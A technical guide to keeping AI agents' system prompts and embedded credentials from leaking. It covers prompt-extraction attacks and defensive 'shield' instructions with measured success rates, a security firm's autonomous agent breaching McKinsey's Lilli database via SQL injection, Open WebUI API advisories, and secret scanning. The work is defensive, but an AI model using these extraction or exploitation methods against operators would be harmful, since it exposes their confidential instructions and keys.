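This is a single engagement with an unknown model, so it doesn't show how often the technique works. But a tester who only tried to extract the system prompt would have passed this assistant, so a long run of refusals is poor evidence of safety when the attempts are variations on one idea.

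### How much a defensive instruction helps

The simplest defense is to add a line to the prompt telling the model not to reveal it. *Just Ask* tested this on four models with known prompts. The average similarity between the extracted and real prompts fell from 0.72 to 0.68, or 6%, though it rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A much longer instruction describing the attack techniques and how to respond to them lowered the average to 0.59, an 18% reduction.

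Li and colleagues also tested a short instruction, and their results suggest that 6% understates its effect. ExtraHerO's similarity score fell only from 81 to 73, but the share of key terms it recovered fell from 50% to 15%. An answer can stay on the prompt's topic, which keeps the similarity high, while leaving out the tool names and limits an attacker wants. But none of these attacks was designed to get around the instruction, and a real attacker would adapt. The instruction is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but operators shouldn't put anything in the prompt that they would leave out without it.

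Jawad and Brunel automated the search for better wording. In their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), a language model writes five candidate "shields", short texts to add at the end of the system prompt. The software tests each one with 50 attacks and a set of ordinary questions. The language model then sees the best shields so far with their scores and writes five more, for up to ten rounds. The score to minimize is:

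```
leakage + 100 × max(0, 0.9 − usefulness)
```

Usefulness compares the shielded prompt's answers to ordinary questions with those from the unshielded prompt, which would score 1. Suppose a shield cuts leakage from 0.8 to 0.3 but lowers usefulness to 0.8. Its score is 0.3 + 100 × 0.1 = 10.3, which is worse than the 0.8 without a shield, so the search discards it.

The researchers kept the Raccoon attacks out of this search and used them only for testing. The table shows how often those attacks recovered the full meaning of 30 application-style prompts.

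| Model | No defense | Short instruction | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 4% |

Answers to ordinary questions stayed about as good as before. This is a large improvement from a few extra sentences, and it works with models that the operator can reach only through an API.

However, the percentages are averages over all the attacks, and an attacker needs only one to work. A 5% success rate over 59 attacks means about three successes per prompt on average, although they may be concentrated on a few weak prompts. The judge also counts only replies that keep the prompt's full meaning, so a reply that revealed only the $200 limit would count as a failed attack. Jawad and Brunel didn't test attacks that take several turns, and they note that a shield may not work against new kinds of attack.

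Other defenses work outside the prompt. AdvGuard, built by Nayan and colleagues, looks for users who keep rephrasing related questions during a session. In tests, it caught at least 91% of attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless ones. At that upper rate, a shop that receives 600 harmless messages a day would block about 20 of them. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who spread their questions over several accounts, and they caution that lower measured leakage doesn't prove confidentiality.

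*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that runs before the model answers. It appends a sentence announcing that the model will disclose its prompt, and measures the probability that the model gives to each word of that sentence. Those probabilities follow a different pattern after an attack than after a harmless question. When tested on attacks it had not seen before, the detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless question at least 94% of the time. But the harmless questions in the system prompt tests came from a general-knowledge dataset. A customer who asks how a shop decides on refunds sounds much more like an attacker, so the false alarm rate in a real support chat could be much higher.

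### Why protect the stored copies at all

An operator should expect a determined user of a public agent to learn its general rules, probably some tool names, and perhaps specific limits. If users can get this much by chatting, why protect the save path?

The objection is mostly right in one situation, when a shop runs a single public agent whose prompt contains only lines customers may read. Hiding the stored text then achieves little. The shop could publish the prompt, as Anthropic and xAI do with theirs, and would only need to stop outsiders from changing it.

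Most platforms store more than users can extract by conversation, and they store it verbatim. *Arbiter* (2026) collected the complete prompts of three coding agents from published software. Codex CLI's prompt, which *Just Ask* could reconstruct only roughly, was a plain text file of about 22,000 characters in a public repository. *Arbiter* assembled Gemini CLI's prompt from the source code with every optional section switched on, so it included instructions that many sessions never use. Anyone who obtains such a copy doesn't have to guess which parts are invented and can immediately use any key in it.

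A stored copy can also expose every agent on a platform at once. In February 2026 the security company CodeWall aimed an autonomous attacking agent at Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. The agent started without credentials and gained full read and write access to the production database within two hours, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 API endpoints that required no login and then used SQL injection. The database contained 95 system prompts and, according to BeyondMachines' *Autonomous agent exploits SQL injection in McKinsey AI platform Lilli*, 384,000 configurations of AI assistants.

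AI Incident Database's *Incident 1412* records that McKinsey confirmed the flaw, fixed it within hours, and said it had found no evidence of access to client data. The detailed counts probably all come from CodeWall, which had an interest in making the breach look large. Even so, the case answers the objection well, because Lilli was for McKinsey's employees. An outsider had no chat window in which to try the attacks described above, but still reached the prompts through the database. BeyondMachines points out that an attacker with this access could also have silently rewritten the prompts with a single database command, which is much worse than reading them.

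Extracting system prompts by conversation is slower than reading them from an API endpoint that exposes them. *Just Ask* allowed 20 attempts per model, so an attacker with the same limit might need up to 10,000 attempts to cover a platform with 500 agents. The platform could notice and limit these messages. If an API endpoint lists agents with their full configurations, the same attacker needs one request, or a few if the list has several pages, and the traffic looks like ordinary use.

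Some prompts exist only as stored copies, so customers can't extract them by conversation. Examples are unpublished drafts, archived agents, and version 3 of the refund prompt, into which the manager pasted the payment key. These are also likely places to find a key, since Microsoft saw makers paste credentials into agents while developing and debugging them. The shop's fraud team may also have its own agent, whose prompt lists the patterns that trigger an investigation. Customers can't talk to that agent, so they could read its prompt only if the platform leaked a copy.

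## Control who can read the prompt when an agent is saved, loaded or exported

A stored prompt can leak without any attack on the model. A web application usually stores an agent as a single record, and the easiest way to answer a request about the agent is to send the whole record, including the prompt. The page then shows only the agent's name and picture, but the prompt has also reached the user's browser, and anyone who opens the developer tools can read it.

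### The Open WebUI advisory

Open WebUI is a chat platform that organizations run on their own servers. According to Open WebUI's *Models*, an administrator can wrap a language model in a preset with its own system prompt, documents and tools. Open WebUI calls this preset a "model", but it is in effect an agent configuration.

When an ordinary user logged in, the page automatically requested the list of available models from `/api/models`, and the reply contained the system prompts that administrators had set for those models. *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how a regular user can reproduce the flaw by logging in and reading that reply. The reporter tested version 0.6.40, and the flaw affected every version before 0.8.9. The security company SentinelOne attributes it to an endpoint that returned the full model object to any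 signed-in user.

The flaw scores 6.5 out of 10 (medium) on CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities. An attacker needs only an ordinary account and can't use the flaw to change or disable anything, but the loss of confidentiality is rated high. The score is the same whether the exposed prompt only sets a tone or contains a payment key. The advisory cites OWASP's 2025 entry on system prompt leakage, which advises keeping secrets out of system prompts. An administrator who had followed that advice would have exposed little more than the prompt's wording.

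Open WebUI fixed the flaw in version 0.8.9. According to a later advisory, `/api/models` lists models without revealing their system prompts, so the fix evidently removed the prompt from the endpoint's response. This matches the reporter's recommendation to send regular users only the model's name and other non-sensitive details.

The OSV entry dates from July 13, 2026, but GitHub published its advisory on May 14, according to GCVE's *GHSA-JH9G-8JQW-M2QX* (2026). NVD's *CVE-2026-45351 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, followed a day later. The fix was available by March 28, when an automated update recorded on alexlebens.dev (2026), a code-hosting site, moved one server from version 0.8.10 to 0.8.12. Administrators who installed updates promptly therefore had the fix at least six weeks before the flaw became public. A team that relied only on the Python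 package database, the source of the OSV entry, would not have heard about the flaw until July.

### Permission to use an agent and permission to read it

The server still sent the prompt in other replies after it was removed from the list. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2728* (2026), when someone gave a group "read" access to a model so that its members could chat with it, any member who knew the model's ID could also open its edit page. The server correctly refused to save changes, but it had already sent the prompt as part of the edit form. Version 0.9.5 fixed this.

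A copy of Open WebUI's code on Hugging Face shows how an access check that works as intended can still leak a prompt. The server checks whether the user owns the model, has a "read" grant, or is an administrator with access to everything. If so, it returns every field of the model's record, including the prompt, along with a flag for whether the user may edit it. The prompt leaks because "read" covers both using a model and seeing how it works.

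This second flaw exposed the same field but scored only 4.3. The ratings differ only in loss of confidentiality, which was rated high for the first flaw and low for the second. A platform owner deciding how urgently to fix such a flaw would learn more from reading a few of the exposed prompts than from either score.

The second advisory suggests a separate "use" permission and guesses that it would cover 99% of cases where people now grant "read". Open WebUI's current documentation, *Groups*, still lists only two levels. "Read" lets people view and use a model, while "write" also lets them change, delete and share it. Making a model public gives "read" to every signed-in user, so before version 0.9.5 an administrator who made a model available to the whole company probably made its prompt available too.

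Some teams may want everyone who can chat with an agent to be able to read its prompt, because colleagues can learn from each other's prompts and notice bad instructions. But the agent's owner should make that choice deliberately, rather than share the prompt as a side effect of letting people chat. The chat platform LibreChat requires edit permission to view the full agent record.

According to Rapid7, a third flaw affected Open WebUI before version 0.9.0. Four of its routes passed requests for any model to Ollama, a program that runs open models locally, without checking whether the user had access to that model. One of these routes, `/api/show`, returns a model's details, which in Ollama can include a system prompt.

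Open WebUI fixed these three flaws in three separate releases. Its code is open and outsiders report what they find, whereas a company that hosts a closed platform can fix the same mistake without publishing anything, so these fixes don't show that Open WebUI is less safe than its competitors.

### Responses that echo the instructions

A server that never sends the stored record to a browser can still send the prompt, by passing on the model provider's reply. Besides the system prompt in its `instructions` field, OpenAI's response object has a `tools` field, which lists the tools that the model may call. Even a request to stop a response returns this object, as OpenAI's *Cancel a response* shows. If the shop's server forwards it unchanged, a customer can read both the refund agent's prompt and the definition of `issue_refund` in the browser. The difference in the server's code is tiny:

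```
return response                # the answer, instructions and tools
return response.output_text    # only the answer
```

Programmers choose the first line because the page needs other fields from the object, such as its ID or status. They should copy those fields by name.

OpenAI's Realtime interface, which apps use for spoken conversations, also sends out the instructions. The server opens each session with a `session.created` event, and OpenAI notes that its default instructions are visible there. The forum post *Realtime API reveal internal Intructions* contains such an event from a 2024 model, which tells the model to be witty and talk quickly. Leaking that default text is harmless, but an operator's own prompt goes in the same field. *Server Events (Part 1)*, a reference for this kind of interface from the cloud provider Core42, lists `instructions` among the contents of `session.updated`,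 the event that follows a change to the session.

Who receives these events depends on the connection. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* describes how a browser can connect directly to OpenAI through WebRTC, a standard for live audio and video. The shop's server then can't remove anything from the events. The browser can also send a `session.update` event with new instructions, so a customer who tampers with the page could presumably replace the prompt as well as read it. Alternatively, the shop's server can hold the connection and pass on only the audio and the transcript. OpenAI recommends WebRTC for browsers because it works better on unreliable networks, so the safer arrangement may sound worse on a bad connection. The direct connection is acceptable for an agent whose prompt customers may read and whose limits are enforced in code.

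OpenAI also lets developers store a prompt on its servers and refer to it by ID, which keeps the text out of the page's code. However, the `session.updated` event returns the session's new state, so developers should check whether it includes the prompt before relying on the ID to hide it.

Software that imitates OpenAI's interface can have the same problem. Llama Stack, an open-source server for AI applications, used to leave the `instructions` field out of its response objects. A change submitted in October 2025 adds the field to match OpenAI's specification (s-akhtar-baig, 2025). A platform that had been safely forwarding whole objects from Llama Stack would start exposing its prompts after such an upgrade, even if its own code had not changed.

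### Prompts in code that users download

Some prompts reach users because developers put them in a web page or an installed program. In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the website for Grok, xAI's chatbot, was exposing the prompts for its characters. The characters included a romantic anime companion called Ani, a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist whose prompt began, "You have an ELEVATED and WILD voice. You are a crazy conspiracist."

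The passages 404 Media quoted were embarrassing, but they gave nobody access to anything. xAI had published Grok's main prompts three months earlier, so even a company that is open about some prompts may have others it wouldn't choose to show. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025) classed the episode as a hazard because a persona designed to spread conspiracy theories could cause harm, and did not treat the exposure of the prompts as the harm.

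A much larger leak followed at the end of March 2026. Anthropic distributes its coding agent Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Developers compress such code before release, and a debugging file called a source map links it back to the original. Trend Micro found that version 2.1.88 included a 59.8 MB source map containing the complete original code. Nolan (2026) puts this at about 500,000 lines in 1,900 files. According to NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*, the code included comments, internal constants and every system prompt string.

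Anthropic removed the package and called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had made more than 40,000 copies by then. Within 24 hours, criminals were offering fake copies containing credential-stealing malware.

NodeSource traces the source map to a bug in Bun, the tool that built the package. Bun generated source maps even when developers had switched them off. The bug doesn't explain why the file ended up in the published package, so Anthropic's account and NodeSource's can both be right. The bug is a reason for other developers to inspect the finished package instead of trusting a build setting.

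InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit commenter on this leak, who argued that attackers who know the system prompts no longer have to guess what language will subvert the model, and that defenses against prompt injection are easier to bypass once attackers know where they are. The second argument is stronger, because the defense code was hard to read before. The leak revealed less about the prompts, because a program that assembles its prompt on the user's computer has to contain the text. *Just Ask* had a copy of one coding agent's prompt that came from decompiling the package.

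For a hosted agent, developers can avoid the problem completely by having the browser send the agent's ID and the customer's message, and having the server add the prompt. The build script should also stop a release if the package contains an unintended source map, or if a search of the finished code finds a distinctive sentence from any prompt.

### Drafts, old versions and exported files

Developers usually protect the live record first and add drafts, history and copying later, often with separate code. Each of these features can bypass the original check.

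A draft may contain text its author would have deleted before publishing, so it needs at least the same protection as the live prompt. If the support manager sends a colleague a link to a draft, the server should require the colleague to log in and have edit permission, rather than accept anyone with the link. Drafts can become public by accident. Nolan writes that days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had accidentally made nearly 3,000 files public, including a draft blog post about an unreleased model.

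Version history should also require edit permission, and the server should send old prompts only when an editor asks for a particular version. An editor who opens the refund agent to fix a typo doesn't need versions 3 to 8, which still contain the payment key. If the page loads them anyway, the editor's browser extensions can read them too.

Someone who clones an agent normally becomes the owner of the copy and can read its prompt. If everyone who can chat with an agent can also clone it, they can read the prompt. Cloning should therefore require the same permission as reading the full record.

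Once someone downloads a configuration as a file, the platform's permissions no longer apply to it. Open WebUI exports JSON, and a user can save all the custom models they export in a single file. Open WebUI's *Workspace* describes a separate permission for each kind of export, and administrators always have these permissions. Separate permissions are sensible because an employee who only occasionally edits a prompt doesn't need to export prompts in bulk.

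Open WebUI also has a Share button, which leads to a public community site. The page for one shared preset, Open WebUI's *Open Web UI Assistant*, shows the entire system prompt under the model's settings. That prompt only tells the model to help people install the software, and its author presumably meant to publish it. Someone sharing the refund agent might expect to publish a working assistant without revealing its instructions, so a Share button should first show the exact text that will become public.

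An export should leave out credentials and name the connection that each one served:

```
"connections": [
  { "name": "help desk", "credential": "reconnect after import" }
]
```

The person who imports the file then connects the agent to their own help desk account. This only covers credentials stored in their proper fields. A key that someone typed into the system prompt is exported with it, so the platform also has to scan the prompt for secrets.

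If an export omits the system prompt, importing the file can erase the prompt from an existing model. In the copy of Open WebUI's code on Hugging Face, the prompt is stored in the model's `params` block. If the imported file has no `params` block, the import step creates an empty one and overwrites the existing model's block with it. An import is safer if it leaves missing fields unchanged and clears a field only when the file explicitly marks it for clearing.

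### The refund agent's record for an editor and for a user

The remedy for most of these leaks is a field-level read permission, a rule that decides for each field of the record who receives it. In practice the server needs two response formats. After the support manager's cleanup, an editor who opens the refund agent should receive something like this, with the prompt shortened here:

```
{
  "id": "agent_41",
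  "name": "Refund assistant",
  "description": "Ask about returns and refunds",
  "can_edit": true,
  "version": 10,
  "model": "example-model",
  "system": "To request a refund, call issue_refund ...",
  "tools": ["look_up_order", "issue_refund", "open_ticket"],
  "help_desk_token": { "is_set": true, "changed": "2026-11-20" }
}
```

A customer, or a colleague who may only chat with the agent, should receive this:

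```
{
  "id": "agent_41",
  "name": "Refund assistant",
  "description": "Ask about returns and refunds",
  "can_edit": false
}
```

The server should build the second reply from a list of permitted fields. If it instead takes the full record and deletes `system`, the prompt will leak as soon as a programmer adds a field such as `draft_system` or `previous_versions` and forgets to delete that too. When a programmer forgets to add a field to the permitted list, something is missing from the page, and somebody will notice and report it.

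Hiding the prompt with the page's own code doesn't work either, since the text has already reached the browser by then.

The editor doesn't receive the help desk token. It is a write-only field, which means that an editor can set or replace the value but nobody can read it back through the editor. The server needs three rules for saving such a field:

1. If the request leaves the field out, keep the old token.
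2. If the request contains a new token, replace the old one.
3. If the request contains an explicit empty value, delete the token.

Without the first rule, someone who corrects a typo in the prompt would disconnect the help desk. Some editing forms show a row of dots in place of the token and, if carelessly implemented, save the dots as the new token. Sending only `is_set` and a date avoids this.

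Short replies are also faster. If a platform has 500 agents with prompts of 6,000 characters, a list with full records sends three million characters of prompts every time someone opens the page. Sending only a name and description, about 200 characters per agent, reduces that to 100,000. According to the release notes on alexlebens.dev, Open WebUI's developers made the reply that lists functions, which are small programs that extend the platform, more than 99% smaller by removing the source code. A team that struggles to get time for security work can therefore present this change as a performance improvement. Open WebUI's change also broke the list with a server error, so developers should test the pages that use a reply before trimming it.

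### Check every route that returns the record

The two formats help only if every route uses them. For the refund agent, the rules could look like this:

| Request | Someone who may only chat | Someone who may edit |
|---|---|---|
| List agents | Name and description | Name and description |
| Open one agent | The short record | The full record without credentials |
| Save | Refusal | ID, new version number and time |
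| Open a draft | Refusal | The draft |
| View history | Refusal | Dates and authors, then one version on request |
| Clone | Refusal | A new agent without credentials |
| Export | Refusal | A file without credentials, if they also have export permission |
| Chat | The answer | The answer |

Even an editor gets only a short reply after saving, because the editor's browser already has the text. A short reply would also have kept the prompt out of the build log in the earlier example, where a script printed the whole reply. Open WebUI's code, by contrast, returns the full record after someone creates a model, updates it or merely changes who has access to it. Failed saves need their own rule because an error message can quote the text that the server rejected.

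A reviewer can check an existing platform in an afternoon or so:

1. Get the complete list of routes from the web framework, including old versions of the API, search, and live connections such as WebSockets. Don't rely on the documentation, which may leave out routes that only the platform's own pages use.
2. Create a test agent whose prompt contains an unusual sentence, and let an ordinary test account chat with it but not edit it.
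3. Call every route from that account with the agent's ID, and search the full replies for the sentence. Looking at the page isn't enough.
4. Repeat this with a second agent that the account may not use at all. This finds missing checks like the one behind `/api/show`.
5. Move the access check and the choice of format into one shared function, and make new routes call it.

Permissions need a separate review, because Open WebUI's groups can add permissions but not remove them, and members of a subgroup inherit the permissions of its parent groups. Someone who joins a small project team can therefore gain access to models shared with the whole department. Administrators can open a "Preview Access" view that lists the models, documents and tools a particular user can read, including those inherited from parent groups. The view doesn't list the fields within each model, so it would have looked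 normal while `/api/models` was sending out every prompt. Administrators' own access also needs a review, because a default setting lets each of them see every model on the platform, including private ones.

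## Scan the prompt for secrets before it is saved

Read permissions limit who receives a prompt, but every editor can still see a payment key inside it, and every model call still sends the key. A platform can catch the key by scanning the text before saving it, while the support manager still has the sentence on the screen. Secret scanning is an automatic search for strings that look like credentials. Most research on it concerns source code, and prompts differ from code in ways that affect the results.

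### How often agent files contain secrets

GitGuardian, which sells secret scanning, searches public code on GitHub. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), people added 28.65 million new secrets there in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in the configuration files that connect agents to tools through MCP. Of these, 2,117 (8.8%) worked when it tested them.

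Secrets end up in agent configurations partly because of setup guides. GitGuardian notes that guides for popular MCP servers show people how to put an API key or database password directly into the configuration. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% need credentials and 53% rely on static keys or tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard for granting limited access without handing over a password. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* reports that the recommended setup for 48% of 19,402 servers uses an `.env` file, a separate text file of settings. This keeps the key out of the agent's configuration but collects many secrets in one readable file.

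Skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, are closer to system prompts. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found credentials written into 107 of them, about 0.6%.

The rate in a private platform may well be higher, because people are less careful where they don't expect outsiders to look. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It also found that 28% of incidents began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people type as freely as they do in a prompt editor.

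### How a scanner recognizes a secret

The most dependable clue is a known format. Many issuers begin their keys with a fixed prefix, such as `AKIA` for Amazon's cloud or `AIza` for Google's, both of which appear in the list of patterns in Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*. A scanner describes each format with a regular expression, a compact pattern of permitted characters and lengths. The refund agent's payment key would match this one, which means the prefix followed by 12 capital letters or digits:

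```
pay_live_[A-Z0-9]{12}
```

Ordinary prose rarely matches such a pattern. But the scanner needs a rule for every issuer, and new issuers keep appearing. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025 and cites them as an example of how protection lags behind new providers.

Rules written for code can also fail in prose. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated fake keys and varied the text around them. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six of the nine key types it normally detects if a comma or a closing bracket followed the key. Its rules for those types accept only certain characters after a key, such as a space, a quotation mark or a semicolon. The set Mishra quotes doesn't include the period, so these rules would presumably also miss a key at the end of a sentence, like the one in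 the refund prompt.

Mishra's own scanner missed every SendGrid key that ended in a hyphen, about one in 64. The first fix solved that problem but stopped the rule from working on keys followed by a hyphen. A team that borrows rules from a code scanner should therefore test each rule with a fake key in quotation marks, in brackets, before a comma and at the end of a sentence, and repeat the tests after every change.

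Some keys have no recognizable prefix, so scanners also measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

```
H = − Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

The sum runs over the different characters in the string, and p(c) is the share of the string that character c makes up. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a string in which no character repeats gets the highest score possible for its length. The payment key `pay_live_FAKE7Q2M9X4T` has 21 characters. The underscore appears twice and the other 19 characters once each:

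```
H = 19 × (1/21) × log2(21) + (2/21) × log2(21/2)
  ≈ 3.974 + 0.323 ≈ 4.30 bits per character
```

The phrase "thank you for waiting" also has 21 characters. Three are spaces, five letters appear twice and eight appear once, which gives 3.69 bits. The key scores slightly higher, and both are above 3.5, the default threshold of a scanner that Gorijala (2026) describes in *SecretSifter*. A scanner that applied this threshold to whole sentences would flag most of the prompt.

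Scanners therefore limit which strings they score. The entropy rule in Mishra's scanner scores only unbroken strings of at least 20 characters between quotation marks. This excludes the phrase, but also the payment key, because the manager didn't put quotation marks around it.

No password of 11 characters or fewer can reach 3.5, because a string of n characters can't score more than log2(n), which is 3.46 for 11 characters. Many harmless strings do reach 3.5, including commit hashes, the long identifiers of saved versions of code, which look as random as keys. *Argus* (2025) found many of them among the false alarms from TruffleHog, another popular scanner.

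Nearby words help to separate these cases. A random string after "password" or "API key" is more suspicious than the same string after "order number". But agent instructions often mention credentials without containing any. Chen and colleagues searched the written descriptions of the skills they studied for credential-related words and found them in 4,127 descriptions. They then checked the three sentences around each hit and kept only those that matched a pattern, such as a credential word together with a verb like "send" or "store". That left 309 descriptions. A rule that warns about every mention of a password would therefore be nearly useless for prompts.

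A trained classifier can combine such clues. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies one to issue reports, the free-text descriptions of problems that people post on GitHub. It finds candidate strings with 761 regular expressions, then uses a small language model to classify each one as a real secret or a placeholder, based on the string and 200 characters of surrounding text.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter instead labels every word or part of a word in a text, so it doesn't need a pattern to match first. It is small enough to run in a web browser. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested it on short synthetic sentences in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, and its success depended heavily on how the sentence was phrased. It found 71% of secrets when a clue came before the value ("the password is ..."), 42% when the clue came after it and 36% when there was no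 clue.

### Asking the issuer whether a key works

None of these methods shows whether a key is still valid. To check, a scanner can send the issuer a harmless request with the key and see whether the issuer accepts it, as Truffle Security's *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* explains. GitHub's *Validity checks* describes periodic checks of this kind, which typically only read data and use endpoints that return no personal information.

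The check discloses several things:

- The issuer learns that someone used the key, when, and from which network address. This can trigger an alarm at the company that owns the key, or make a forgotten key look as if it were in regular use.
- If the scanner mistakes one issuer's key for another's, it sends a working credential to the wrong company.
- Whoever sees the result learns whether the key works. Someone with a list of stolen keys could paste them into prompts and let the platform test them, so the result should go to security staff and not to the editor.
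- A connection string contains the address of the server to contact. An attacker could write one that makes the scanner send requests into the platform's own network.

The source code of keyhog, an open-source scanner, shows sensible precautions against the last problem. The scanner makes live checks only if the operator switches them on, uses only encrypted connections, refuses private network addresses and doesn't follow redirects. A platform that hosts other companies' agents should also ask its customers for permission before making live checks, because it would be logging in with their credentials.

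Some key formats include a checksum, a value derived from the key's other characters, so a scanner can check a possible key without disclosing anything. Datadog, a monitoring company, computes the checksum for these formats. If the one in the string doesn't match, the string is not a real key.

A string that fails a live check may still be a working secret, because many credentials, such as the password for the shop's order database, have no public service that could confirm them. GitGuardian estimates that companies miss 46% of critical secrets if they only act on confirmed ones, though the exact figure deserves some caution because the company sells detection of unconfirmed secrets. A platform can make an alert more urgent when a check succeeds, but it should not close the alert when a check fails.

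### Measured accuracy

A scanner's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall is the share of real secrets that it finds. The table shows results from three studies. Gorijala's figures come from code sent to browsers by 56 of one organization's web applications.

| Text | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue reports (Rahman and colleagues) | TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
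| | Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| | IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Web applications (Gorijala) | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 35.9% |
| | SecretFinder | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| | SecretSifter | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| Source code (de Bourcy and colleagues) | Privacy Filter | 75.0% | 96.5% |

TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets in one study and 36% in another. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers built their tests. Rahman and colleagues collected candidates with regular expressions and then labeled them, so their test left out any secret that matched none of the expressions. Gorijala's collection contains many keys for Microsoft's cloud that lack an obvious prefix, and it also counts as secrets 40 identifiers that aren't secret by themselves. Mishra similarly found that TruffleHog missed an Amazon key that stood alone but detected it when the matching secret was nearby.

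The researchers built the tool that got the best result in the first two groups. Gorijala acknowledges developing some of SecretSifter's rules while knowing what kinds of credentials that organization had. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) may have the more useful finding for a platform. It ran nine scanners on 194 credentials from the same organization. All nine missed the same 27 credentials (13.9%), so running them together would still have missed those.

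None of these studies tested system prompts. Issue reports are probably the closest match, since they also mix prose with pasted technical text. A platform should build its own test set from a few hundred of its prompts, with fake credentials inserted in the ways its users would write them.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means for 10,000 saves

Because most saves contain no secret, even a 1% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose people save agents 10,000 times in a month and 50 of those saves contain a live secret. That 0.5% share is close to what Chen and colleagues found for skills. A scanner with 90% recall catches 45 of the 50, but it also flags 1% of the other 9,950 saves, or about 100. Of the roughly 145 alerts, 45 (31%) are correct.

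The next table compares this scanner with a looser and a tighter one. The rates are invented, but the trade-off between them is typical.

| Rule | Secrets caught | Secrets missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: 98% recall, 5% false-alarm rate | 49 | 1 | About 500 | 9% |
| Medium: 90% recall, 1% false-alarm rate | 45 | 5 | About 100 | 31% |
| Tight: 70% recall, 0.1% false-alarm rate | 35 | 15 | About 10 | 78% |

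Changing from the medium rule to the tight one avoids about 90 false alarms but misses ten more live keys. If an editor needs a minute to dismiss each false alarm, the company saves an hour and a half a month but stores those ten keys in its database, backups and logs. On these numbers, the time saved does not justify the added risk. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) likewise argues that recall matters more than precision, since one missed secret can lead to a serious breach.

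The argument is weaker when the scanner interrupts people. Editors who have dismissed several wrong alerts in a row will dismiss the next one without reading it, and the scanner's real recall then falls below its measured recall. Blocking saves with the tight rule and showing a warning for whatever else the medium rule finds could cause this. If the medium rule also finds everything the tight rule does, those warnings cover ten real secrets and about 90 false alarms.

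The platform can reduce false alarms without missing any secrets by recording each exact string that an editor dismisses in a given agent. People save the same prompt many times, and without this record, a harmless order number could trigger the same warning at every save.

The rarity of secrets also explains why published scores look better than results in practice. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.985 for a fine-tuned model, but half of the 3,000 test samples were secrets. When Rahman and colleagues moved from their benchmark to 178 real repositories, precision fell from 92% to 51%. Recall also fell, from 93% to 87%, so unfamiliar text probably contributed to the drop in precision.

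### In the browser, on the server or in the background

Scanning in the browser gives the fastest feedback, and if the rules run there, the key never leaves the manager's computer. The IssueGuard extension instead sends the text to a server for classification and highlights the secret after about 0.2 seconds on average. Rahman and colleagues note that companies may have privacy concerns about this design, although they can run the server themselves. An editor that autosaves drafts has to scan before each autosave, because otherwise the key reaches the platform's server before the manager presses Save.

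A browser check is easy to bypass, since a script can call the API directly. The server therefore has to scan every configuration again before it writes anything to the database or a job queue. This applies to drafts, imports, clones and restored versions as well as ordinary saves, and to tool descriptions as well as the system prompt. A few hundred regular expressions take very little time on 6,000 characters, so they can run inside the save request:

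```
findings = scan(all text fields)
if a finding matches a known key format:
    refuse the save
else if a finding only looks suspicious:
    ask the editor to confirm, then save
else:
    save
```

If the scan fails, the safest response is to leave the text unsaved in the editor and ask the manager to try again. This is tolerable when the rules run on the platform's own server, but if every save depended on an outside scanning service, an outage there would stop everyone from saving.

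Background scanning happens after the platform has stored the text, so it can't prevent the first copies. It suits slow classifiers, live checks and applying new rules to old text. The main reason not to rely on it alone is that blocking keeps a credential from becoming part of the history, according to GitHub's *About push protection*.

### Blocking, warning and replacing

GitHub's push protection is a good model for blocking. When a developer uploads code that contains a recognized secret, GitHub refuses the upload until the developer removes the secret or chooses a reason for allowing it. GitHub records a closed alert if the reason is "It's used in tests" or "It's a false positive", and an open alert if it is "I'll fix it later". By default, anyone with write access can bypass the block, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, but GitHub logs the decision and emails the owners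 and security managers who follow the repository. An organization can also require designated reviewers to decide on bypass requests.

An agent builder can copy nearly all of this, except perhaps the "I'll fix it later" option, because once the manager saves a live agent, the next customer's message sends the key to the model provider, possibly within seconds. If a string matches the format of a live key, the platform could offer only "this is a false positive" and have a second person confirm it.

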